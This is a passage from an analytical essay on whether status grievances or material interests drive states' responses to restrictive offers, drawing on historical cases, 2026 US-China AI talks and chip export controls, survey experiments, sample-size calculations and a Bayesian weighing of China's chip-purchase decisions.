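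The Japanese navy's plans strengthen the security reading, because they gave it reason to reject any treaty that limited the battleship it wanted. In October 1934, the month the talks began, its general staff asked for designs for a battleship with 18-inch guns. The result was the *Yamato*, which Japan laid down in 1937 at roughly 64,000 tons, when the other powers were keeping to 35,000. Japan hid the project so well that, according to U.S. State Department records, the French government still could not be certain in 1938 that Japan was building ships above that size.

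Britain's offer was also not very credible. *NAVAL TALKS IN LONDON*, a press report of October 1934, repeated a Daily Mail report that America had refused to recognise Japan's claim to equality. Simon assured Davis that Britain would make no agreement that harmed its relations with Washington. Tokyo could therefore doubt whether America, the country it most wanted to equal, would ever sign the preamble.

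Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty. The formal conference opened in London on 9 December 1935, according to the U.S. State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*, and Japan walked out in January 1936. Japan's refusal shows that equality in a preamble was not enough, but it may still have had a status grievance, because the text below the preamble would have listed unequal fleets.

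### Russia's seat at the table

By 1997 NATO was preparing to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, and Russia objected. On 27 May President Boris Yeltsin and NATO's leaders signed an agreement that created a Permanent Joint Council, where Russia could discuss European security with the alliance but could not veto its decisions. In July NATO invited the three countries to join. The next year Russia became a full member of the G8, the group of leading industrial democracies, although it had the smallest economy in the group.

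On the status reading, Russia put up with a measure it hated because the West gave it a rank above its economic weight. The seats it received were public and brought little material gain, so they look like a good test of whether status alone can soften an objection.

But NATO also said that it had no intention, plan or reason to put nuclear weapons in the new member states, and that it did not expect to station large combat forces there permanently. These assurances addressed a security interest directly. Russia also depended on Western loans, which gave it an economic reason not to quarrel. Yeltsin faced communists and nationalists in parliament, so he needed a result he could show at home, and a place among the world's leading powers was easier to show than assurances about military deployments.

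More importantly, Russia couldn't have stopped the enlargement. Yeltsin said in March 1997 that he still considered it a mistake and wanted to limit the damage to Russia. He was taking what he could get, so his acceptance can't show what he would have given up for recognition.

Russia suspended its participation in the Permanent Joint Council with NATO in March 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the approval of the UN Security Council. The bombing humiliated Russia because its new partners had ignored it, and alarmed it because they were using force against a friendly state. Russia kept its seat in the G8, which it could do without giving anything up.

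### The AI dialogue of September 2026

During Xi's state visit to Washington, he and Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China gained a good deal of recognition, so its acceptance might seem to show that respectful terms can bring it into AI agreements.

The two governments used different names for the dialogue. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake.

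When reporters asked about the US choice of term for artificial intelligence, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected it, according to Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Beijing neither adopted the term nor protested it. This let both sides save face, and in this case Washington seems to have cared more about the wording than Beijing did.

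The formula that describes the whole relationship is closer to an offer of equal status. After the May summit in Beijing, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) spoke of "fairness and reciprocity". The September fact sheet spoke of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", as the Chinese text did. Adding a word gave China no chips and no money. (The title of the new fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), still left "respect" out.)

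China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, explained what Beijing means by the three words. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), reciprocity means that "neither side stands above the other", which is a plain claim to equal status. But he also said that fairness rules out seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", and that respect covers each country's core interests and major concerns. Washington designed its chip controls to preserve an American lead, so it would have trouble defending them if it accepted Wang's definitions.

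Nothing suggests that Beijing accepted them. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, had already found that the two governments meant different things by the agreement they reached in May, and called this "a mutually useful ambiguity". If Beijing asked for the extra word, it may have wanted either the recognition or a phrase to quote in the next argument about chips.

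Chinese officials then linked the formula to AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the dialogue as integral to a relationship based on the three words (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October, Wang said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI jointly (Global Times, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). That sounds like a claim to membership in a group of two. But Guo wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, which would give every other country a voice.

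Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered some of the same recognition. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he said the talks should show how two major countries can combine competition with responsible leadership. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators had taken the American interest in talks as a different kind of compliment, believing that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

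China also had material reasons to agree. Bessent said future discussions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Early warning of such an incident would help China whether or not the United States also showed it respect. The channel also requires little so far. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

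If the dialogue takes nothing away from a country and adds 1 to its security, Arden's total is +2 and Belmar's is +8, so both would join. Neither government agreed to slow its developers, cap their computing power or withhold a model. China's acceptance is therefore very weak evidence of how it would respond to a restraint proposal.

### The understanding on military decisions

Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen summit that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but according to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called more generally for AI to always remain under human control. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should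 control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. A strict rule requiring an officer to check each decision would slow it down. But Bessent's version covers only "major" operations, and "involved" could mean that a general approves a plan and the software makes the remaining decisions. Without a definition or any way to verify compliance, each military can probably go on as before.

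Bessent also said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to maintain their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China was agreeing with a government that still openly intended to stay ahead of it. That weakens the recognition and leaves China's material loss unchanged.

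### An offer that would test restraint

A proper test would take a limit that China has already refused and offer it again with recognition of equal status. The limit might be a common ceiling on the computing power that any developer may use to train one model, with inspections in both countries. It should be low enough that Chinese laboratories would otherwise soon exceed it, but not so low that no government would consider it.

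Mediators could first propose the ceiling in plain technical language. If Beijing refused, they could return with the same ceiling and the same inspections, and add the recognition:

- The preamble would state that neither country stands above the other, in Wang's own words.
- The two countries would sign as joint founders, and their representatives would take turns in a chair with purely ceremonial duties.
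- Both governments would declare in public that the agreement changes nothing about export controls, trade or future access to chips.

If Beijing accepted the second version, a status grievance would be the most likely reason for its earlier refusal. Mediators would still have to rule out the simpler possibility that Beijing had been ready to accept and only needed a face-saving concession, which they could do by lowering the ceiling and asking again. A government that only needed kinder wording should refuse any lower ceiling, while one that values its rank highly should accept some reduction.

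If Beijing refused both versions, mediators could offer the first one again and add something that restored China's material position, such as access to equipment for making memory chips. Acceptance would then point to an economic or security interest. Mediators would have to withhold this offer until the end, because a government that expected it to follow a refusal would have a good reason to reject the earlier versions.

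Washington could remove one visible sign of inferiority without supplying more chips by replacing the rule that limits China to half of American sales with a fixed number that allows the same quantity. Chinese companies would gain almost nothing, since Bessent has spoken of a "paucity of orders" for the H200. If Beijing cared a great deal about the change, a desire for chips would hardly explain it. The offer might still fail as recognition, because Chinese buyers would still need American licences.

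Credibility is the hardest condition to meet, because the United States would have to accept the ceiling too. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Until an American government is willing to limit its own developers, Beijing can reject an offer of equal restraint simply because it doesn't believe the offer.

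## Experiments that hold the material stake constant

Experimenters can make ordinary people the same offer, politely to some and rudely to others. This is roughly the comparison we would want for governments, but Washington has never made one government the same chip offer both ways. Suppose a residents' committee offers 200 delivery drivers the same gate hours, and a coin toss decides which drivers also hear a sneering remark about their trade. All of them lose the same deliveries, so if the drivers who heard the remark reject the offer more often, the remark is the likely reason. The experimenters don't have to estimate what a missed delivery is worth.

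Holding the material stake constant makes these experiments less realistic. Most participants are students or members of the public deciding about small sums of money or imaginary treaties. The experiments are therefore good at showing that an insult can change a decision, but much worse at showing that it changed a particular government's decision.

### The same split with different alternatives

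In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let the proposer choose between two ways of dividing ten points. One option always gave eight to the proposer and two to the responder, and the researchers varied the other.

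| What the proposer could have offered instead (proposer–responder) | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| Nothing else | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

A responder who rejected the offer lost two points in every row, so a player who cared only about points would never have rejected it. The 18 per cent who rejected 8–2 when the proposer had no choice must have disliked the unequal result itself, since there was nobody to blame for it. The rate rose to 44 per cent because responders knew that the proposer had passed over an equal split.

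Poland had the same kind of knowledge under the Diffusion Rule, because Washington had openly offered other allies better terms. The bottom row suggests that a cap looks more generous when compared with a total ban.

But these players were strangers with no rank to lose, so they must have been punishing unfairness. The game shows that people will pay to respond to bad treatment even when the loss is fixed. A status grievance requires this willingness, but other motives can also produce it.

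### Money that hardened opposition

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested a similar idea on people with a great deal at stake. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Everyone read a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful compromise. A randomly chosen third read only that deal, another third read it with a material benefit added, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession by the other side added.

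One deal for the settlers meant giving up 99 per cent of the West Bank. The added benefit was $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years, and the symbolic concession was that Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return. Israel would absorb no refugees even under the basic deal, so the concession made no material difference. In one of the student versions, Israel would recognise the Palestinians' right to a state and apologise for the wrongs done to them.

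The results depended on whether participants held the issue as a sacred value, meaning that they refused to trade it away for any benefit, however large. Among the settlers, 46 per cent held the land sacred, and 54 per cent of the students held both Jerusalem and the right of return sacred. Money reduced opposition among the other participants but made those with sacred values angrier and more supportive of violence. Symbolic concessions made those with sacred values less angry and less supportive of violence.

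The effects of the symbolic concessions were fairly large. Among students with sacred values, a concession cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by 48 per cent. If 30 per cent would otherwise have been that angry, about 18 per cent still would be. Among settlers, a concession cut the odds of intense support for violence by 75 per cent. However, the average fall in settlers' support for violence just missed the usual threshold for significance, and Ginges and colleagues reported no fall in support for violence among the students, only a fall in anger.

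The symbolic concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that anyone would carry out the deal. The researchers checked this because a side that apologises may be more likely to keep its word. The result makes the recognition itself the most likely cause.

The backfire appears to conflict with the acceptance rule, under which more money always brings a government closer to accepting. The rule can still explain it if the offer is itself a slight. Belmar, the invented ally that cares a lot about rank, starts at −7, and compensation of 2 should raise it to −5. If the payment looks like a bribe and lowers Belmar's rank by another half step, that subtracts 3.5 and leaves Belmar at −8.5, lower than before the offer.

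But people can hold a value sacred without having a status grievance. A settler may refuse to sell land for religious reasons that have nothing to do with how anyone ranks Israel. When a government angrily refuses compensation, its anger is evidence against an economic interest, but it doesn't establish that the government is defending its rank.

### Iran's nuclear programme

Technology can also become sacred, even without centuries of history behind it. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 1,418 Iranians online about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programmes. Some participants also read that the United Nations would pay Iran $40 billion, and others that it would impose further sanctions if Iran refused.

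Fourteen per cent said Iran should not stop the programme no matter how great the benefits. In this group, adding either the payment or the threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger participants expected from other Iranians. In a parallel survey of 579 people about nuclear weapons, 13 per cent held the programme sacred, but neither the payment nor the threat backfired.

This looks relevant to chips because participants also rated nuclear energy above nuclear weapons as something Iran needed in order to be treated with respect. If strength had been the main concern, weapons should have come first. The comparison is suggestive, but the statistics behind it are thin:

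- Only 75 people in the weapons survey held a sacred value, so a backfire of moderate size could easily have gone unnoticed.
- A direct test of whether the backfire differed between energy and weapons fell short of significance for anger (p = 0.07) and came nowhere near it for approval (p = 0.55).
- The fall in approval in the energy survey was significant only on a one-sided test. The result for anger was firmer.

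The $40 billion did not persuade participants without sacred values either. Perhaps they didn't believe the UN would pay, or a sum that large meant little to them. An experiment that compares insult with material loss therefore needs a loss that participants believe is real and care about.

### What moves Chinese respondents

Experiments in China have mostly concerned territory and trade. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, presented a hypothetical crisis with Japan and looked for ways leaders could make a retreat acceptable to the public. Four approaches seemed to work: threatening economic sanctions instead of force, invoking China's peaceful identity, accepting UN mediation and emphasising the economic costs of war. Military threats from the United States may have made the public more hostile to a retreat.

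In Quek and Johnston's 2015 survey, the appeal to a peaceful identity and the argument about costs both helped. The appeal to identity is almost purely face-saving, because it changes no territory and costs no money, while the argument about costs is plainly material. This suggests that the same public cares about both appearances and the economy.

The American threat is harder to interpret. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, used "provocation" for cases in which a threat that should lower resolve raises it instead, and proposed an explanation based on honour and reputation. Historical cases may only look like provocation, since states tend to threaten opponents who were already determined. Random assignment removes that problem but doesn't hold the stake constant, because a threat from the US military is a danger as well as an affront.

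Michael Masterson got around this difficulty in *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences* (2022) by using the fact that humiliation carries over into unrelated decisions. If someone who has just felt humiliated then makes a choice about something else, the humiliation gives him no information about what he stands to lose. Lutnick's remark about addiction, by contrast, was both humiliating and a warning about what its targets stood to lose.

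Masterson concluded that governments with a humiliation narrative about a dispute, such as China's, will accept greater losses from fighting than their material interests suggest. An example with invented numbers shows how that makes a settlement harder. Two sides dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting would do 20 worth of damage to each, so either will settle for 30 or more. A deal can therefore give one side anything from 30 to 70. If humiliation makes that side count the damage as only 5, it will demand at least 45. A deal is still possible, but the range shrinks to 45–70 and the other side has to offer more.

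Citizens' anger can also constrain the leaders who stir it up. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) use two survey experiments and a natural comparison to argue that leaders who invoke a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough, even when the provocation is remembered or exaggerated. The earlier experiments by Weiss and Dafoe found that talk of past injustice won approval. If both findings hold, such talk wins approval at first but makes later inaction more unpopular, so a government that invokes humiliation takes a greater risk than one that recites a standard phrase.

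Jiahua Yue's surveys come closest to weighing economic loss against a country's image. *Harnessing the Masses* (Yue 2021) reports surveys of 2,110 Chinese internet users in August 2018, early in the trade war with the United States, and 1,398 in January 2019, including 1,012 who answered both. Each respondent read about one possible outcome, such as China making concessions after new tariffs or standing firm and suffering the tariffs. They then rated the government's strategy from 1 to 5, along with its effect on the economy and how tough China looked to foreigners.

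Standing firm after tariffs scored higher than giving in, by 0.63 points in August and 0.40 in January. Yue estimated how much of the gap came from China's tougher image and how much from expected economic damage.

| Respondents | Effect through China's image | Effect through the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, August 2018 | +0.47 | +0.01 |
| Everyone, January 2019 | +0.48 | −0.20 |
| More hostile to the US, January 2019 | +0.75 | −0.12 |
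| Less hostile to the US, January 2019 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The effect of image barely changed over five months, while the effect of worry about the economy grew from zero to two-fifths the size of the image effect. Among people less hostile to America, the two effects cancelled out. The published version, *External coercion and public support* (Yue, 2025), concludes that people's calculations went beyond sheer nationalism.

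These estimates don't separate status from material interest. A citizen who cared only about money might still value a reputation for toughness, because it is useful in the next negotiation. Yue also varied image and economic loss together in every outcome, and the split between them is based on respondents' own ratings. Respondents who already approved of the government could have rated both its image and its economic results generously for that reason alone.

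### Surveys about technology

Steinberg and Tan's *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2022) is the closest to the subject of AI controls. Between 2019 and 2021, they ran three survey experiments in China about trade, and they repeated the main test in two more experiments about high-tech innovation policy. Reminding people of US protectionism lowered their support for openness in both fields. A survey in Argentina, shortly after the US imposed tariffs on Argentine goods, gave the same result for trade.

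Reminding people of American tariffs reminds them of both lost sales and unfriendly treatment, so the experiments can't show which mattered. Steinberg and Tan mention several possible reasons for the fall in support for trade, including bargaining strategy, fairness, defence of the nation's status and a new sense of vulnerability to foreign governments. They found that wanting to retaliate against the United States explained only a small part of the fall. Most of it was a retreat from trade in general, which might come from resentment or from a sensible fear of depending on any country.

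*Trade cooperation, exclusion, and public perceptions of conflict* (2026) addresses a question even closer to rank, namely whether leaving a country out of a trade arrangement changes how its public sees the member countries. It covers China and the United States. Trade arrangements also bring income, so exclusion is a material loss as well as a slight. No known survey on technology controls varies the slight and the loss independently.

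### A design for AI controls

Such a survey would be fairly easy to write. Every respondent reads that the United States has limited the number of AI chips their country may buy, that the limit will stay the same for ten years, and that the chip available to them is the fourth most powerful its maker sells. Respondents then say whether their government should accept the limit or retaliate by stopping exports of a mineral, which would eliminate some jobs in their country's own mines.

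Two details vary at random. One is the loss: companies will get either 95 or 50 of every 100 chips they want. The other is a remark by an American official:

- **Neutral.** "This is our fourth most powerful chip, and it is the one we have decided to sell them."
- **Demeaning.** "They get our fourth best, and fourth best is good enough for people like them."

The demeaning version is modeled on the H20 episode but leaves out the talk of addiction. Both remarks contain the same facts. Pairing each of the two losses with each of the two wordings makes four groups, and the results might look like this (the percentages are invented).

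| Share who want to retaliate | Neutral wording | Demeaning wording | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Large loss | 65% | 70% | 5 points |

The right-hand column would be close to zero if people cared only about chips, and the two rows would be alike if they cared only about respect. In the invented results both matter, and the table allows a rough comparison of their effects. With neutral wording, losing an extra 45 chips in every 100 adds 25 points to the demand for retaliation. The insult adds 15 points when the loss is small. If each additional chip lost adds equally to the demand, the insult has the same effect as losing about 27 more chips in every 100, which is an estimate of how much weight the public, at least, gives to status.

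The insult matters less in the bottom row, as we would expect if a large loss hides the effect of status. The question could also produce this pattern, because when most people already want retaliation, an insult can't raise that share much further. Asking how many mining jobs respondents would sacrifice would help separate the two explanations, because that number can still rise among people who already want retaliation.

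### Keeping the insult from changing the loss

The hardest part of these experiments is keeping the demeaning remark from changing what respondents expect to lose. They may reason that an official who talks that way will tighten the limit next year, regardless of the written terms.

Evoking a status grievance may also change people's beliefs about the material stake. According to *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, Yiqing Xu and Jiannan Zhao reminded some of 1,890 internet users of China's history of foreign invasion. The reminder increased both their sense of national humiliation and their belief that foreign actions were meant to slow China's rise, which is a belief about material interests.

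The survey should therefore ask, after the main question, how many chips the respondent expects the country to receive in five years. If people who read the demeaning remark expect fewer, part of its effect comes from an expected material loss. As in Masterson, an extra group could read about a slight unrelated to chips, such as one at a sports ceremony, before reading the neutral version.

A rude remark also differs somewhat from a low rank. The Diffusion Rule gave Poland a low rank in polite language. Another version of the experiment could imitate Poland's case by replacing the remark with a statement that neighbouring countries have no limit. It would also have to say that investment won't move to those countries, because otherwise the lower rank would again mean a loss of income.

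Researchers need to test in advance whether respondents grasp the size of the loss. In Yue's January survey, the threat of tariffs on all Chinese goods, about $500 billion worth, lowered approval no further than tariffs on $200 billion worth had, probably because the numbers were too big to mean much to respondents. A description such as "Your phone's AI assistant will be two years behind" may work better than a count of processors.

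### How many people the survey needs

Even if an insult has no effect, two random groups will rarely give identical answers. Researchers usually want no more than a 5 per cent chance of mistaking such an accident for a real effect, and an 80 per cent chance of noticing the effect if it exists. In the standard formula these choices appear as 1.96 and 0.84. Suppose half of the neutral group want retaliation and the aim is to detect a difference of ten points. A yes-or-no answer split evenly has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so

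people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.10² = 392

That is enough to compare one wording with the other, using 784 people in all. Finding out whether the insult matters more when the loss is small takes a larger sample, because the researcher is subtracting one difference from another and all four groups add their own random error:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.25 ÷ 0.10² = 784

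With four groups, the survey needs 3,136 people to detect a ten-point gap between the two effects, and four times as many, or 12,544, to detect a five-point gap. Yue's January survey had about 466 people for each of its three outcomes. That is enough to detect a ten-point difference between two outcomes, but too few to compare one such difference with another.

A ten-point effect is a reasonable target for the experiment to detect. The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014) described a Chinese survey in which support for sending troops to disputed islands fell by 13 or 14 points when the question mentioned possible harm to the economy. Nobody knows whether insulting wording in a question about chips would have a comparable effect. A small pilot would help, mainly by showing whether the baseline for the neutral version is near 50 per cent.

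### Answers that people hide

Chinese respondents may not want to tell a stranger that their government should accept an American limit. If the same share of those who hold that view hide it in every group, the survey can still show the insult's effect but will understate it. Suppose 50 per cent truly want retaliation after the neutral remark and 60 per cent after the demeaning one, and three in ten of the others pretend to want it. The survey will record 65 and 72 per cent. The measured effect is then seven points instead of ten, and detecting it takes about 690 people per group instead of 392.

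The problem is much worse if the insult itself makes people hide their views. Suppose half of each group truly want retaliation, so the insult has changed nobody's mind. Everyone answers honestly after the neutral remark, but after the demeaning one, a fifth of those who don't want retaliation say they do because they feel obliged to sound patriotic. The survey will then record 50 and 60 per cent support. The researcher will report a ten-point effect that doesn't exist, and a bigger sample will make it look more certain.

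A list question helps hide each respondent's opinion. Half of each group see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, without saying which. The other half see the same four plus "our government should accept the limit". The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who agree with the extra statement. List questions give much noisier results than direct questions, so the sample would have to be several times larger.

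Censorship causes a different problem by shaping what people know before the survey starts. If Chinese media have spent a week on an American insult, respondents who read the neutral version already have the insult in mind, and the measured effect will be too small. If censors have removed reports of companies running short of chips, people may not believe the survey version that describes a large loss. Running the same survey in Poland or Switzerland would show how much of the result depends on China's media environment.

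There is some reason to think that Chinese respondents don't just repeat the official line. Yue compared more than 500,000 social media posts about the trade war with foreign ministry remarks and Global Times editorials, and found noticeable differences in substance. But Yue warned that the online samples leaned towards richer people in cities, and that censorship may have biased the posts in the government's favour.

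### From publics to leaders

Even honest answers would come from people who don't set policy. Xu and Zhao found that the victimisation narrative had no effect on respondents with a college degree, and most of China's leaders are graduates. If education protects leaders in the same way, a national survey would exaggerate how much insults affect them.

The Iranian survey suggests the opposite error, that an average across the whole public would have understated how strongly people close to the regime felt. Participants who held the nuclear programme sacred felt closer to the regime than other participants did, and they were more common inside Iran (15 per cent) than among Iranians abroad (10 per cent).

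For *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon ran one of the few experiments on people with real authority, using political and military leaders attending an executive programme at Harvard. Fear of losing status made participants more inclined to keep putting money into a failing investment, while a sense of power gave some protection. So experience of high office doesn't seem to make people immune to status concerns. But leaders on a Harvard course are a poor sample of the officials who decide chip policy in Beijing, and persisting with a bad investment is quite different from retaliating against an export control.

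Interviews have reached more senior people than experiments have. For *Reframing Sacred Values*, researchers interviewed leaders in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict to compare their answers with those of their publics. Ginges and colleagues also quote two such interviews from 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, wanted Israel to apologise for 1948 before any negotiation over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised a Jewish state. Both men's answers resemble those of the people surveyed. But they were also negotiating in a way, and an apology is an easy thing to demand at the start, so their statements are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

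A leader who doesn't feel insulted may still have to act on an insult. Trager (2024), in *A Preference for War*, argues that aggressive rhetoric by a foreign leader raises the approval that domestic leaders can expect from fighting and lowers the value of compromise. If so, public reaction directly affects policy and is useful to measure even if ministers are calm in private. How far this applies to Beijing is uncertain, because its leaders don't face elections and partly control which insults the public hears about.

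Foreign experts seem to take Chinese public anger seriously. In a survey of 799 international-affairs specialists in countries including Japan, India and Australia, *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* found that China's publicity was more likely to push them towards standing firm than towards compromise. Specialists who spoke Chinese felt warmer towards China than the others but favoured tougher policies. People who advise governments can evidently favour policies that don't match their feelings, which is a reason not to infer a leader's motives from how offended he sounds.

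A sample of 799 is just large enough for two groups of 392, so researchers could test one insult at one level of loss on people whose jobs resemble those of policymakers. They would need 3,136 such people for all four groups. The officials who approve chip imports in Beijing, whose answers matter most, are very unlikely to take part.

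## Combining the evidence in one case

The officials who approve chip imports in Beijing won't answer a survey, so an analyst has to infer their motives from their actions. They told companies to stop ordering the H20 about a week after an American cabinet member insulted its buyers, which suggests a status grievance. But they then limited imports of the better H200 for months without a comparable insult, which suggests a different motive. The analyst can use Bayes' rule to weigh the two observations against each other.

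### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. Suppose a neighbour thinks the delivery driver is equally likely to object to the caretaker's book out of pride or because of lost deliveries, so the odds are 1 to 1. The committee offers to pay for the deliveries, and he refuses. The neighbour reckons that a proud driver would refuse 80 per cent of the time, and one who cared only about money 20 per cent of the time. The refusal is then four times as likely if he is proud. This figure, 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is

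odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds that pride was the motive rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. A likelihood ratio of 1 would have left the odds unchanged, however dramatic the refusal was.

A second observation multiplies the odds again. Its probabilities have to be estimated given the first observation, because a driver who has already refused money in anger is more likely to be angry the next day.

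### Weighing the H20 and the H200

All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and another analyst would choose different ones.

Each of the three motives starts with a probability of one third. A government offended by the remark would quite likely have acted within days, so the prompt notice gets a probability of 0.6 if the motive was status. A government with an economic or security interest had reasons to discourage purchases in any month, as Beijing had done since 2024, so a notice this soon after the remark gets a probability of 0.3 under either of those motives.

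Nvidia told the American securities regulator in August that China's government had restricted H200 sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The estimated probability of these continued limits is 0.2 if status was the main motive, because a government that mainly wanted respect had less reason to refuse a better chip that came without an insult. It is 0.7 if the motive was economic interest, since Huawei still needed customers. For security interest it is 0.5, because foreign chips create dependence but a shortage of computing power also weakens a country.

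| Illustrative figures | Status | Economic | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Prompt discouragement after the insult | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Continued H200 limits, no fresh insult | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The two multiplied | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Result | 25% | 44% | 31% |

Each result is the product in its column divided by the sum of the three products, 0.48. (The equal starting probabilities cancel out.)

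In odds form, status against economic interest starts at 1 to 1. The prompt H20 notice favours status by 2 to 1, which raises the odds to 2 to 1. The H200 limits favour economic interest by 3.5 to 1 (0.7 ÷ 0.2), which lowers the odds of status to 4 to 7. Economic interest comes out ahead because the H200 evidence is stronger than the H20 evidence.

Economic interest is the most likely single motive, at 44 per cent, but it is still less likely than the other two combined. The evidence better supports the broader conclusion that the main motive was material, meaning either economic or security interest, which has a probability of 75 per cent.

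### When one judgement changes the answer

The figure of 0.2 is the easiest to dispute. Anger from July may have lasted into the winter, and the terms of the H200 sale were arguably demeaning. Americans were also still talking about addiction. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," as The Korea Times reported. He was arguing against the sales and he isn't an official, but the word may have been just as offensive in Beijing.

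An analyst persuaded by these points might raise 0.2 to 0.5, which would put status in the lead at 45 per cent. Other defensible changes also move the result, and not always towards status.

| Illustrative change | Status | Economic | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Continued limits under status: 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Prompt discouragement under economic interest: 0.6 instead of 0.3 | 17% | 61% | 22% |
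| Status starts at one half, the others at one quarter each | 40% | 35% | 25% |

The third row is at least as plausible as the second, because H20 sales had reopened only the day before the insult. In the last row, the starting odds depend on how the motives are counted. Giving three motives a third each sets the odds at 2 to 1 against status, simply because the material stake is counted under two names.

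So the calculation can't establish that economic interest was the main motive. Status and economic interest are level when the disputed figure is 0.35, and two analysts who agree on every other number can reach opposite verdicts if one puts it higher and the other lower. Their disagreement is fairly narrow. It concerns how long Beijing stayed angry and how it saw the H200 terms. They should publish both results. Even in the version that favours status most, the two material motives together come to 55 per cent.

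The disagreement may also shrink if they find another relevant observation. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* relays a July 2026 report that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). A government protecting its chipmakers would favour their chips for the tasks they could do well enough, while an offended government has no obvious reason to divide purchases that way. Suppose that, if China limits purchases at all, the chance that the limit takes this form is 0.1 under status grievance, 0.4 under economic interest and 0.3 under security interest. Even with the disputed figure at 0.5, the probabilities of the three motives become 19, 53 and 28 per cent.

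### Errors that change the verdict

Three summaries of the Financial Times report about the insult count as one observation. An analyst who treats them as three multiplies by 0.6 and 0.3 three times instead of once, which raises the probability of status grievance from 25 to 57 per cent without any new information. The figure of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong could be counted twice in the same way, because Financial Express credits it to Reuters and CNA's article appears to be the same Reuters report.

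Separate reports help to establish that something happened, but they don't add evidence about why. On 1 December 2026, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of smearing its business environment. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* carried the Associated Press account, and The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* carried Bloomberg's. Because two agencies reported it, the ministry almost certainly issued the statement, but the two reports count as only one piece of evidence about its motive.

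Researchers are also drawn to cases that involve insults, which distorts the sample. The H20, for example, is famous because of what Lutnick said about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington offers China 20 chips over the years and that insults accompany five of the offers. Beijing discourages purchases of four of those five chips and 12 of the other 15, which is 80 per cent in both groups. An analyst who studied only the five could wrongly conclude that the insults made the difference. The analysis should therefore begin with every chip that Washington allowed China to buy, including those offered without an insult.

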